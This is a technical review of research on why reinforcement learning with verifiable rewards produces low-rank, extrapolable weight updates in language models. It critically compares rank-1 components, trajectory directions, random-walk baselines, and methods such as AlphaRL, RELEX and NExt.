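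Rank is a fragile measure because any small disturbance makes zero singular values slightly positive. An update can therefore have full rank even when one component accounts for nearly all of its norm. In the less extreme case in the last row, the effective rank is close to the maximum, yet the leading share is over twenty times that of a random matrix.

A component can hold a large share of an update's norm without being important for performance. Suppose the update is diag(3, 1) and every input has the form (0, x). The leading component holds 90 per cent of the squared norm but has no effect on the output, because the second component produces the whole change.

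Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, found something similar in small networks trained from scratch on three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97. In the two smaller network sizes, keeping half of the singular components in each matrix preserved about 90 per cent of the squared norm, but accuracy fell from about 99 per cent to between 3 and 87 per cent, depending largely on the weight decay used in training. These networks learned everything from random starting weights, whereas RLVR makes small changes to a model that can already solve many problems. The result therefore shows only that the components' share of the norm can differ from their contribution to performance. Ye and colleagues report the opposite pattern in RLVR, where the rank-1 component holds less than half of the squared norm but provides most of the gain in reasoning.

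A trajectory direction comes from a different matrix. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the update at each checkpoint as one row of numbers, stack the rows into a matrix, and decompose it. Suppose that after t steps the update is t times the identity matrix. For a two-by-two weight matrix, the rows are (1, 0, 0, 1), (2, 0, 0, 2), (3, 0, 0, 3) and so on. All are multiples of the first, so the stacked matrix has rank 1 and a single trajectory direction describes the whole run. But the update itself has full rank at every step, and its singular values are all equal.

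Conversely, an update can have rank 1 at every checkpoint but change direction between checkpoints. For example, an update that is diag(1, 0) at one checkpoint and diag(0, 1) at the next has rank 1 both times. Cai and colleagues decompose each checkpoint separately, and Wei and colleagues point out that a leading component found this way may rotate during the run. The two papers use the term "rank-1" for different objects.

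In Xu's networks, two to six trajectory directions were enough to restore 95 per cent of the final accuracy, but truncating the individual matrices ruined it. Each trajectory direction contains as many numbers as the weights it describes, so this is less of a simplification than it sounds.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains an added matrix whose rank cannot exceed a chosen limit. A successful adapter proves that a low-rank solution exists, but unrestricted training may produce a quite different update. For example, if all inputs have the form (x, 0), the updates diag(3, 0) and diag(3, 1) produce identical outputs. A rank-1 adapter could learn diag(3, 0) even if unrestricted training ended at diag(3, 1). Ye and colleagues compared a rank-1 adapter with the leading component of an unrestricted update and found a cosine similarity near zero.

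An adapter's rank limit is also a poor guide to how much of that rank training uses. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 8 to 256 increased the effective rank of the learned update only modestly. Two other adapter designs trained less than 0.6 per cent of the parameters, yet their updates had a higher effective rank than the update from training all the weights.

### Low rank and sparsity

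An update is sparse if it leaves most individual weights unchanged. Rank instead depends on how the rows and columns relate to one another. The identity matrix is very sparse but has full rank, while the matrix of 1s changes every weight but has rank 1. Two matrices can also have the same singular values and differ in sparsity. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has no zeros, and its singular values are 3 and 1, the same as those of diag(3, 1), which has two zeros.

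*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Depending on the model, 68.5 to 96.0 per cent of the weights had not changed. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, and in the four models whose ranks the paper reports, the average rank of the updates was 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum. In the model from *DeepSeekMath*, 68.5 per cent of the weights stayed the same and the average rank was 99.4 per cent of the maximum.

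This result contradicts the low-rank claims only if "low-rank" means that few singular values are nonzero. Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure how unequal the singular values were.

Rounding may also contribute to both findings. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with about eight significant binary digits. For a weight near 0.02, neighbouring values are 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 disappears when the weight is stored. Mukherjee and colleagues also treat any difference of up to 0.00001 as no change. If training produced an update of exactly rank 1 with mostly tiny entries, rounding would erase many of them and alter the others by irregular amounts, leaving a sparse update of nearly full rank.

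Some evidence suggests that the sparse pattern itself matters. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a training run but allowed only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. The second model scored 72.2 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 69.8 per cent for the first model. The two models had 90.5 per cent of their weights in common, and all their weights matched within a tolerance of 0.0001. The match within 0.0001 is hard to interpret without knowing how many weights moved by more than that during training.

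An update can also be dense but low-rank. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models that control robots. In the modules that handle the time step, reinforcement learning produced dense updates with an effective rank of 6 to 30, compared with 250 to 650 for imitation learning. Updates to the attention layers and other large matrices remained high-rank.

### Rescaling the leading component

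To test whether the rank-1 component is enough for performance, researchers add it to the starting model without the rest of the update. This removes most of the update's norm if the leading share is small, so they usually enlarge the component until its norm matches that of the full update. If the component has a share s of the squared norm, the enlarged version is

$$\widehat{\Delta W} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\,\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

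The factor is only 1.05 for diag(3, 1), where s is 0.9. It rises to 2.36 when s is 0.18, the median that Ji and colleagues measured in one model, and to 5 when s is 0.04. Cai and colleagues report an unsquared fraction of 19.3 per cent for a DAPO-trained model, which gives an s of about 0.04 when squared.

Cai and colleagues write the rescaling factor as a ratio of L2 norms, using a symbol that often denotes a matrix's largest singular value. With that meaning, the factor would always be 1, because the rank-1 component and the full update have the same largest singular value. Ye and colleagues write the ratio with the Frobenius norm, whose square is used here, and explain that without rescaling the rank-1 component would be too small to take effect.

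A factor of 5 creates an update that training never produced, in which an input along the leading direction changes the output five times as much as it did in the trained model. If the rescaled model performs as well as the fully trained one, the leading direction is sufficient at this higher strength. The other 96 per cent of the squared norm may still have contributed to the trained model's performance, because the rescaling could compensate for removing it.

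Good controls can separate the effect of the direction from that of the enlargement. Ji and colleagues ran several when they tested transfer between models. They took the update that reinforcement learning had produced in a language model and added 5 per cent of it to the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B, which also accepts images. In every version below, they also moved the recipient's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the language model's weights from before reinforcement learning. The scores are for MathVista, a set of 1,000 mathematics questions with images.

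| What they added from reinforcement learning | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.7 |
| Full update | 76.7 |
| Leading components at their original size | 75.2 |
| Leading components, all enlarged tenfold | 78.5 |
| Leading components, rescaled matrix by matrix | 81.0 |
| Full update, enlarged by the same factors | 77.6 |
| Random directions with the norm of the full update | 74.1 |
| Smallest components with the norm of the full update | 73.1 |

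The leading components made almost no difference at their original size, so enlarging them was necessary. But enlargement alone was not enough, because enlarging the full update by the same factors gave a smaller gain, and random directions of the same norm gave none. The rescaled components also beat the enlarged full update by 3 to 6 points on the three other benchmarks with complete controls. This is good evidence that the leading directions have a special role, at least for transfer to another model, though the components that transfer best may not be the ones that improved the original model.

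### What a random walk looks like

The natural comparison for a training trajectory is a random walk, which has no preferred direction and in which each step is independent of the ones before. Suppose one direction accounts for a large share of the trajectory and the weights move steadily along it. We need to know what the same measurements would give for a random walk before we can conclude that training follows a simple path.

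A random walk in very many dimensions looks simple because its later checkpoints resemble earlier ones, even though every step goes in a new direction. Two random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, so the similarity between two checkpoints comes from the steps they share. Checkpoints 400 and 500 share their first 400 steps, so the cosine between their updates is 400/√(400 × 500), or 0.89.

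Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the consequences for principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average position before decomposing the stacked checkpoints. In a long random walk, component k holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first holds about 61 per cent. This holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite variance, provided the steps can point in many more directions than there are steps. Momentum, which makes each step continue part of the last one, does not change these fractions for long walks.

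Wei and colleagues measure updates from the starting model and do not subtract the average. The figures for that case are this report's own calculation. If all steps have length 1, the product of the positions after s and t steps is the smaller of s and t. Decomposing the table of these products for a long walk gives component k the share

$$\frac{8}{\pi^2(2k-1)^2}$$

of the squared norm. The first direction thus holds 8/π², or 81 per cent. In a walk of T steps, the coefficient along it grows as sin(πt/2T), the rising quarter of a sine wave, which is close to a straight line. The fit is measured by R², the share of the coefficient's variation that the line explains.

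| Random walk in very many dimensions | Measured from the start | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first direction | 81% | 61% |
| Share of the second direction | 9% | 15% |
| First direction's share of the top five | 84% | 68% |
| R² of a straight line through the first coefficient | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Wei and colleagues report that the first direction accounted for 81.4 per cent of the top five directions' total in one representative matrix, and that R² exceeded 0.98 in most matrices. A random walk would produce at least as large a share and an R² only slightly lower.

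Actual training is unlikely to be a pure random walk, since the reward pushes the weights in some direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, resembled a random walk with drift, meaning random steps plus a constant push. In a long enough run, the first principal component aligns with the drift. But a random walk without drift also has a dominant first component, so finding one doesn't show that the weights drifted.

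Some researchers have compared optimisation paths directly with random walks. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing text for language models, used random walks with the same step sizes as the real paths and concluded that much of the low dimensionality in its smaller models was compatible with a random walk. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that the first component held 68 to 83 per cent of the variance in small networks, 5 to 20 standard deviations above the share in its random walks. That rules out a pure random walk, but the number of standard deviations exaggerates the difference. In very many dimensions, the first component's share varies so little between random walks that a few percentage points can amount to many standard deviations.

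### Measurements that can show structure

Testing a direction on checkpoints that were not used to find it can distinguish drift from a random walk. In a random walk, later steps are perpendicular to earlier ones, so movement along a direction found in an early window stops when the window ends. A direction fitted to the first 15 per cent of the walk would capture only about 0.81 × 0.15, or 12 per cent, of the squared norm of the final update, whereas under pure drift it would capture all of it. Distance from the starting model also helps distinguish the two, because four times as many steps take a random walk twice as far and a steady drift four times as far. A good straight-line fit within the window does not distinguish them.

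The leading share and the effective rank of a single update can show structure when compared with those of a random matrix of the same size. A leading share of 4 per cent is large for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, because the leading component would hold only about 0.1 per cent if the entries were random. The number of non-zero singular values is of little use, because noise and rounding can raise it to the maximum whatever the underlying structure.

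Testing for implicit reward overfitting requires running the model with and without the component, using random directions of the same norm as a control. These figures cannot replace that test because they do not measure what a component does. A dominant trajectory direction and a successful small adapter can both occur even if the update's rank-1 component does nothing useful.

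## How much of the reasoning gain one direction carries

In the most direct test of the rank-1 component, Cai and colleagues enlarged it to the norm of the full update and added it alone to the starting model. On average, the resulting models reached 99.17 per cent of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. "One direction" here means one per matrix, and a language model has hundreds of matrices.

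The norm in the paper's rescaling formula is ambiguous, but it must be the Frobenius norm, because the paper reports that the leading component has 19.3 per cent of the norm of a DAPO update. If the norm were the largest singular value, that share would always be 100 per cent and the formula would not enlarge anything.

### Keeping one component of each update

The reinforcement learning runs used five algorithms: PPO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. Most of the models were Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the runs also included Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. The totals given are 8 models and 7 algorithms in the paper's abstract, but 13 and 10 in its introduction. The 10 algorithms include supervised fine-tuning and other comparison methods. The opening chart shows a weaker result than the title claims, because it keeps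 the top 1 per cent of components, which is about 41 in a matrix with 4,096 singular values.

Cai and colleagues measure success by relative accuracy, which is the accuracy of the reduced model divided by that of the fully trained one. The abstract wrongly describes this as the share of the gain that the component recovers. In their DAPO run on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MATH-500 was 62.25 per cent after a twentieth of the training and 80.95 per cent at the end, so the early checkpoint already had a relative accuracy of 77 per cent. A reduced model with a relative accuracy of 99.17 per cent would score 80.3 per cent, which is 96 per cent of the improvement after that checkpoint. The two measures are close when recovery is nearly complete, but they differ greatly for the partial recoveries below.

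The leading component alone was enough to produce most of the reasoning gain. It was slightly less effective than the full update early in training and matched it at later checkpoints. When Cai and colleagues tested components one at a time, the leading one did best, and performance declined as the singular values got smaller. Several other components with large singular values also improved reasoning substantially.

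Accuracy rose quickly as the leading component was enlarged, then levelled off, peaking when the component's norm was about 0.7 times that of the full update. A component that starts with 19.3 per cent of the full update's norm would have to be made 3.6 times larger (0.7/0.193) to reach that peak. Because its original size is well below the peak, the leading component probably did not produce the whole gain by itself in the trained model.

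Cai and colleagues also had the starting model continue from the first 20 tokens of each response by the rank-1 model, roughly its first sentence. The starting model then performed almost as well as the fully trained one. On a geometry problem that the starting model got wrong, both the fully trained and the rank-1 model began with "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me" and reached the right answer. If an opening sentence is enough to produce most of the gain, the starting model could already solve many of these problems. Much of the direction's effect may be to switch the model to a more effective way of answering, which is less surprising than storing a new skill in one component per matrix.

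### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

The same procedure failed for supervised fine-tuning and distillation, in which a model is trained to imitate a stronger model's responses. Cai and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, where the stronger model grades the learner's own responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The last column gives relative accuracy on MATH-500.

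| Training method | Average norm of the update | Leading component's share of the norm | Relative accuracy with that component alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |

Recovered accuracy follows the size of the update more closely than its concentration, although Cai and colleagues attribute the contrast to the concentration of reinforcement learning updates. From top to bottom, the norm falls and the recovery rises at every step. The leading share does not follow this order. It is higher for distillation than for DPO, yet distillation recovers almost nothing.

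Enlargement could explain part of this. For supervised fine-tuning, it multiplies the leading component by 13, in an update that is already about a thousand times as large as DAPO's. A change that large may break the model. The distilled model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 64.5 per cent on MATH-500 before any training, according to the overtraining experiments described earlier. If 1.5 per cent is a ratio of accuracies, as defined, adding the component left the model far less accurate than it was before training.

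Damage from enlarging the components cannot fully explain the fine-tuned model's low accuracy. When 90 per cent of the components were kept, which requires almost no enlargement, its relative accuracy was still only 47 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning does seem to depend on many more components than reinforcement learning, but the rank-1 figures exaggerate the difference. Testing several sizes of the leading component for every method would make the comparison fairer.

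The figures for DAPO are exactly 100.00 per cent for every number of components tested, from one component to 90 per cent of them. Cai and colleagues presumably capped the values at 100, since the rank-1 model sometimes beat the fully trained one.

### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

If the leading component changes in a regular way, one could stop training early and calculate the final update. Cai and colleagues' method, AlphaRL, does this. At each early checkpoint, it multiplies the output direction u₁ of every matrix's leading component by the component's enlarged size. It then fits a linear relation between the resulting vectors and the checkpoints' accuracy, using partial least squares, a regression method for data with far more variables than observations. Finally, it sets the accuracy to 1, solves for the predicted vector, and combines that vector with the input direction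 v₁ to form the final update.

The evidence for regularity is an average R² of 0.914 between the directions and accuracy. This is a weak test because the regression uses thousands of coordinates to explain accuracy at far fewer checkpoints. If the direction at each checkpoint were the position of a long random walk in very many dimensions, scaled to length 1, and accuracy rose steadily, the same regression with one component would give an R² of about 0.95.

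A better test is the accuracy of the predicted models. The table gives averages over six benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, first for the actual checkpoint and then for the model that AlphaRL predicted from it.

| Algorithm | After 10% of training | After 40% of training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.6 → 46.5 | 46.3 → 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 39.4 → 43.4 | 45.3 → 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 39.9 → 43.7 | 46.4 → 48.5 | 50.8 |

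At 40 per cent of training, AlphaRL closed 99 per cent of the remaining gap to final performance for DAPO, 66 per cent for GRPO and 47 per cent for RLOO. Cai and colleagues describe the GRPO and RLOO results as 96 per cent of final performance, but the unmodified checkpoints had already reached 88 and 91 per cent. At 10 per cent of training, the method closed between a third and a half of the gap, which matched the unmodified checkpoint at 40 per cent of training for DAPO but not for GRPO or RLOO.

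The method also uses information that an unfinished run would not provide. It fits the relation to test accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks. If that accuracy is relative, computing it requires the accuracy of the fully trained model. If it is absolute, the target of 1 is a perfect score, far above the accuracy of any checkpoint in the fit.

Other groups obtained weaker results with AlphaRL. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, it recovered 65 to 77 per cent of the average gain from full training, using 15 to 20 per cent of the steps. In a separate comparison, described below, it did worse on three of four models than ordinary training with the same number of steps.

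### One direction for a whole run

Wei and colleagues use "rank-1" to mean a trajectory direction, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the claim about the leading component of a single update. Decomposing the trajectory direction and testing its leading component would connect their results to that claim.

Their method, RELEX, works in three steps for each matrix:

1. It records the update at every step of a short initial window and finds the direction v₁ that best fits them all.
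2. It projects each update onto v₁ to get a coefficient c, then fits a straight line, c(t) = at + b.
3. It reads off the line at a later step T and predicts the weights as the starting weights plus c(T) times v₁.

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO on the MATH problems for 500 steps and compared the results with RELEX predictions from the first 75 or 100 steps. RELEX does no training after those initial steps.

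| Model | Steps observed | MATH at the start | MATH after full training | MATH with RELEX | Six-benchmark average, full training | Six-benchmark average, RELEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 75 | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 75 | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 100 | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 47.1 | 46.2 |

These results are good, but they are less striking because much of the gain comes early. With the smallest model, a prediction for step 100 based on the first 75 steps scored 67.8 per cent, which captured 84 per cent of the full gain. The shares for the other two models were 73 and 67 per cent. Extrapolating to step 500 added the last 3 to 6 points.

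The choice of window also favours the method. Wei and colleagues tried windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps. For each model, the main comparison uses the window that gave the highest MATH score at step 500. Scores with the other windows were 0.2 to 3.0 points lower. A user who had not completed the run would not know which window to choose.

### What the weights did after the window

A random walk gives figures similar to the leading direction's 81.4 per cent share and the R² above 0.98, so neither figure shows that training follows a steady course.

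Wei and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, between the predicted weights and those that training produced. The table shows their averages for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a 75-step window, alongside the values for a random walk in very many dimensions.

| Comparison of predicted and actual update | Measured, step 100 | Measured, step 500 | Random walk, step 100 | Random walk, step 500 |
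|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Predicted length divided by actual length | 1.26 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.47 |

The measured values are close to those of a random walk, in which the update stops moving along the early direction when the window ends. They also imply that the update was only about 2.2 or 2.3 times as long at step 500 as at step 100. A random walk would make it √5, or about 2.24, times as long, and steady drift would make it 5 times as long.

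The result is similar when the window covers all 500 steps. The cosine between each actual update and its projection onto the leading direction rose from 0.50 at step 100 to about 0.91, with a peak near step 400. Wei and colleagues attribute the low starting value to noise in early updates. A random walk would start at 0.62 and would also be highest at step 400 among the steps they measured.

So the geometry of the weights in this run gives no evidence that training kept moving in its initial direction. The accuracy of the extrapolated models is stronger evidence that the direction matters. A random walk can pass the straight-line tests, but there is no reason to expect that moving further along its early direction would make a model better at mathematics. With a 75-step window, extrapolating from step 100 to step 500 raised accuracy from 67.8 to 71.6 per cent in the smallest model, from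 79.6 to 85.6 in the next and from 83.7 to 87.0 in the largest.

These results suggest that an early direction can produce most of the gain, even though training reaches similar accuracy through different weight changes. RELEX moves the weights further in that direction than training ever does. Similarly, Cai and colleagues found that their component worked best at several times its trained size.

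The gain depends only slightly on reducing the trajectory to one direction. When they extrapolated the smallest model's raw weights, Wei and colleagues got an accuracy of 70.7 per cent at step 500, compared with 71.6 for RELEX. Five directions gave 70.6 and ten gave 70.5. Wei and colleagues interpret the difference as denoising, with the leading direction keeping the useful signal and dropping random fluctuations. The support for this is weak, because the difference is about one point in one model and the window was chosen for its high score.

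### Where extrapolation breaks down

With Qwen3-8B, extrapolating from 50 to 1,000 steps gave the lowest accuracy of all the windows and distances tested, though the abstract of the RELEX paper cites this setting as an example of continued improvement. The table shows MATH accuracy at a predicted step 1,000.

| Window | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 66.3 | 78.3 | 22.7 |
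| 75 steps | 68.4 | 73.6 | 50.4 |
| 100 steps | 71.2 | 61.3 | 82.4 |
| 125 steps | 71.6 | 50.9 | 85.6 |

Qwen3-8B fell to 22.7 per cent, far below the 73.9 it scored before any training. A longer window helped this model and the smallest one but made Qwen3-4B worse. If a longer window only improved the estimate of one fixed direction, it should have helped all three models. Wei and colleagues conclude that the direction may be less stable in some models and that users must choose the window by testing.

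These failures limit how far one can move along the direction, but they don't refute that it carries the gain at moderate distances. A straight line in weight space eventually leaves the region where small changes have predictable effects, and accuracy on MATH then drops with little sign beforehand. With the 50-step window, Qwen3-8B still scored 84.7 at step 500 but only 57.4 at step 750.

### Whether the weights move in straight lines

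The strongest evidence of steady movement comes from individual weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's path over training. In their main run, R² was near 0.8 for most weights and above 0.7 for over 70 per cent of them. With supervised fine-tuning of the same model, the R² values centred on about 0.4.

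This comparison is more informative than the R² of a leading direction, because a decomposition selects the direction with the smoothest large movement, while individual weights are not selected this way. A single coordinate of a long random walk, fitted against time, has an average R² of about 0.44. The R² for the fine-tuned weights is close to that value, and the R² for the RLVR weights is well above it.

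The result held in 13 settings, including Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each token), three training algorithms and instruction-following data. It also held when Wang and colleagues replaced the AdamW optimiser, which smooths successive updates, with plain gradient descent.

Wang and colleagues had the starting model write a fixed set of responses, then measured the probability each later checkpoint assigned to every token in them. The logarithms of these probabilities also followed straight lines, with R² mostly near 0.8. "Wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less so.

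Weights can move in nearly straight lines even when training is going badly. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by roughly 30 per cent, but the weights' paths stayed nearly straight. An update can also follow a straight path without being low-rank, as the earlier example of a steadily growing identity matrix shows.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the RELEX measurements. If the weights in that run had drifted steadily enough for an R² of 0.8, the predicted and actual updates would have had a cosine well above 0.35 at step 500. The results may differ because Wei and colleagues trained until accuracy levelled off. As the reward stops improving, there is less to push the weights in a consistent direction, so random movement dominates. Measuring R² and the cosine on the same checkpoints would test this explanation.

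Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied overtraining, dispute linearity. They fitted straight lines to the leading components of the first 10 checkpoints of a run and used those lines to predict the next 5. For more than half of the parameter updates, R² was below zero, which means the average of the later values would have been a better prediction than the line. The other groups' good fits are compatible with this result because they mostly describe checkpoints used in the fit, and a path can look straight over a whole run but still be hard to predict from its first part.

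They also tracked the leading component's singular value as a share of the sum of all singular values during training. The share rose early in training, which agrees with Cai and colleagues' finding that the component becomes more effective over time. It rose further when they trained with LoRA. Part of the difference between LoRA and full training comes from the adapters' maximum rank of 64, which keeps the leading share from falling below 1/64, or 1.6 per cent. In a matrix with 4,096 singular values, the minimum is 0.02 per cent.

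The paper's own method, NExt, replaces the straight line with a small neural network. NExt first trains the model with LoRA for 150 steps, saving a checkpoint every 10. The network takes the leading components of two weight changes, one since the start of training and one since the previous checkpoint, and learns to predict the leading component of the change over the next 50 steps. NExt adds 1.5 times the predicted change to the last checkpoint, then continues ordinary training for 100 steps. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks for the smaller models and five for the larger ones. In the table, GRPO means training all the weights.

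| Model | Start | GRPO, 250 steps | GRPO, 400 steps | AlphaRL, 250 steps | NExt, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.9 | 18.9 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 23.5 | 29.5 | 30.7 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.1 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 21.6 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 20.8 | 26.3 | 27.7 | 25.0 | 28.3 |

NExt did slightly better in 250 steps than ordinary training in 400, a saving of 37.5 per cent. AlphaRL did worse than 250 steps of ordinary training on every model except the smallest. (The paper credits AlphaRL to the wrong group but describes it correctly as extrapolation of the leading component.)

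NExt's advantage does not show that nonlinear prediction is necessary. Without LoRA, its score fell to 19.8 on the smallest model and to 28.7 on the next smallest, where 250 steps of ordinary training scored higher. The final 100 steps of real training also helped, raising the smallest model's score from 18.8 to 21.6. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, predicting with a neural network gave 72.1 per cent accuracy at step 500, about the same as the 71.6 per cent from a straight line, while a cubic curve reduced accuracy to almost zero.

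Periodic training may matter more than the form of the curve. Wang and colleagues extrapolated the raw weights and returned to ordinary training at intervals, which corrects errors before they build up. They report the same performance as standard training at 6.1 times the speed. This supports linear prediction over short distances and doesn't require a single direction to last for the whole run.

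### Merging separately trained models

If every successful run moved the weights in the same useful direction, averaging two models trained from the same starting point should preserve that direction and reduce noise. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu and colleagues tested this with published models. Averaging two 7-billion-parameter RLVR models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 63.0 per cent on MATH, which is lower than either model alone (72.5 and 80.1) and lower than their common starting model (71.5). Averaging two other pairs gave 63.3 and 60.8.

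Merging worked much better for two models trained with supervised fine-tuning. They scored 71.5 and 45.5 on MATH, and the model made by averaging them scored 71.9. On GSM8K, the original models scored 86.8 and 86.2, and the merged model scored 94.2.

Wu and colleagues also found that the updates of separate RLVR models were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. They conclude that each run finds its own shortcut. The cosine alone is weak evidence for this because it compares the whole updates. If two updates shared the same leading direction, with 4 per cent of the squared norm of each, and were otherwise unrelated, their cosine would be 0.04. They would look nearly perpendicular even though the useful part was identical. Comparing only the leading components would show whether the runs found different shortcuts.

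The failed averages are better evidence against a shared direction, but they have problems too. The 7-billion-parameter models came from different developers and may need different prompts or answer formats, so a mixture of the two could write answers that the scoring program cannot parse. A similar problem may explain why a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model scored 57.3 per cent on MATH but only 4.8 on the much easier GSM8K. At that size, the averages of two different pairs also have identical scores on both benchmarks (55.64 and 47.34), which may be a copying error.

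The losses were also smaller at that size. Averaging two models gave a score of 47.3 on MATH, below the originals' 52.8 and 67.5 but well above the starting model's 33.9. A more selective method reduced the losses in the larger models. Where two updates changed a weight in opposite directions, Wu and colleagues kept the change to which the model's output was more sensitive. They also randomly removed some of the small changes. Together, these steps raised the first pair's score from 63.0 to 70.8 per cent, still slightly below the starting model's.

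The merging results are compatible with one sufficient direction per run, but they make a single universal direction for reasoning unlikely. Many different directions may be sufficient from the same starting point. This would also fit Cai and colleagues' finding that several components of a single update each improve reasoning.

### Models and tasks covered

Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics problems and Qwen models. RELEX is the narrowest, with three Qwen models, one algorithm and one training set. Most of its models could also have been trained on the MATH problems already, and a small weight change in almost any suitable direction may increase recall of memorised answers.

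Cai and colleagues provide the most varied evidence for the leading component. Besides Llama and GLM, they trained Qwen3-4B to play Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, against a copy of itself. The fully trained model won 65 per cent of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and the rank-1 version won 62 per cent. After 5 per cent of training, the model had won only 3 per cent, so learning to format mathematics answers correctly cannot explain how the rank-1 version recovered most of the gain. On MATH-500, the poker-trained model and its rank-1 version both scored 77 per cent.

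The models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, and the runs were short. Cai and colleagues stopped training once the reward had failed to improve for five consecutive steps. Their 99 per cent recovery therefore comes mostly from the period when training was still raising the reward, before the long phase of repeated training in which prompt overfitting appeared in the experiments described earlier.

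## Why the updates are concentrated, and how small an adapter suffices

If one component per matrix can reproduce most of the gain from RLVR, either training concentrates its changes or the gain needs very little change. Researchers have offered four explanations, based on the form of the gradient, the information in the reward, the closeness of the trained policy to the starting one, and the structure of the original weights. Explaining concentration requires showing why the changes for different tokens and prompts point the same way. Explaining why a small adapter works is easier, because a small solution can exist even if ordinary training never reaches it.

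### The gradient of a single token

Take a layer that turns an input x into an output h = Wx. Let δ be the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to h. A small change dW in the weights changes h by dW x, so the log-probability changes by

$$d\log\pi = \delta^{\top}(dW\,x) = \sum_{i,j}\delta_i\,x_j\,dW_{ij}$$

The gradient for that token is therefore the matrix δxᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢxⱼ. Every row is a multiple of xᵀ, so the matrix has rank 1. Ye and colleagues derive this gradient, multiply it by the advantage, average over tokens, and take the result as evidence that the leading component dominates.

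That last step does not follow, because an average of rank-one gradients can have full rank. Suppose one token has δ = x = (1, 0) and another has δ = x = (0, 1). The average of their gradients is diag(0.5, 0.5), which has full rank and two equal singular values. A step with 256 rollouts of 1,000 tokens adds up 256,000 rank-one matrices, more than enough to give a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix full rank. AdamW, the optimiser in their experiments, also rescales each entry separately, which can raise the rank further.

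Supervised fine-tuning has a gradient of the same form, with an advantage of 1 for every reference token. But Cai and colleagues found that the leading component holds a much larger share of the norm in a DAPO update than in a supervised one. The outer product cannot explain this difference, because both methods have it.

The subtraction in GRPO might explain why the weight updates are concentrated. The update contrasts a prompt's correct rollouts with its wrong ones, so whatever the two groups have in common cancels. If correct rollouts differ from wrong ones in the same way on most prompts, for example by checking a result or finishing in the required format, the differences add up along a few directions. Comparing these differences across prompts would test this explanation. Supervised fine-tuning has no such subtraction and has to fit every word of the reference text.

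### Alignment on the output side

A rank-1 adapter has the same form as a single component. Ye and colleagues trained such adapters with GRPO and compared them with the leading component of an unrestricted update. The adapter adds αabᵀ to each matrix, with a on the output side and b on the input side. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \alpha\,(x^{\top}b)\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \alpha\,(g^{\top}a)\,x$$

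So a moves along the output errors and b along the inputs. Across layers, a was consistently closer in angle to the component's output direction u₁ than b was to its input direction v₁. Ye and colleagues attribute this to RLVR changing which outputs the model samples, which gives the errors a common direction, while the inputs vary with the context.

The equations are symmetric in a and b, so the asymmetry must come from elsewhere, possibly from LoRA's initialization. In the standard set-up, the output-side factor, a, starts at zero and the input-side factor, b, starts at random values. Training therefore determines the whole direction of a, while b keeps part of its random starting direction. This could make a align better under any kind of training, including supervised training. Swapping the two starting values would show whether the asymmetry comes from initialization or from RLVR itself.

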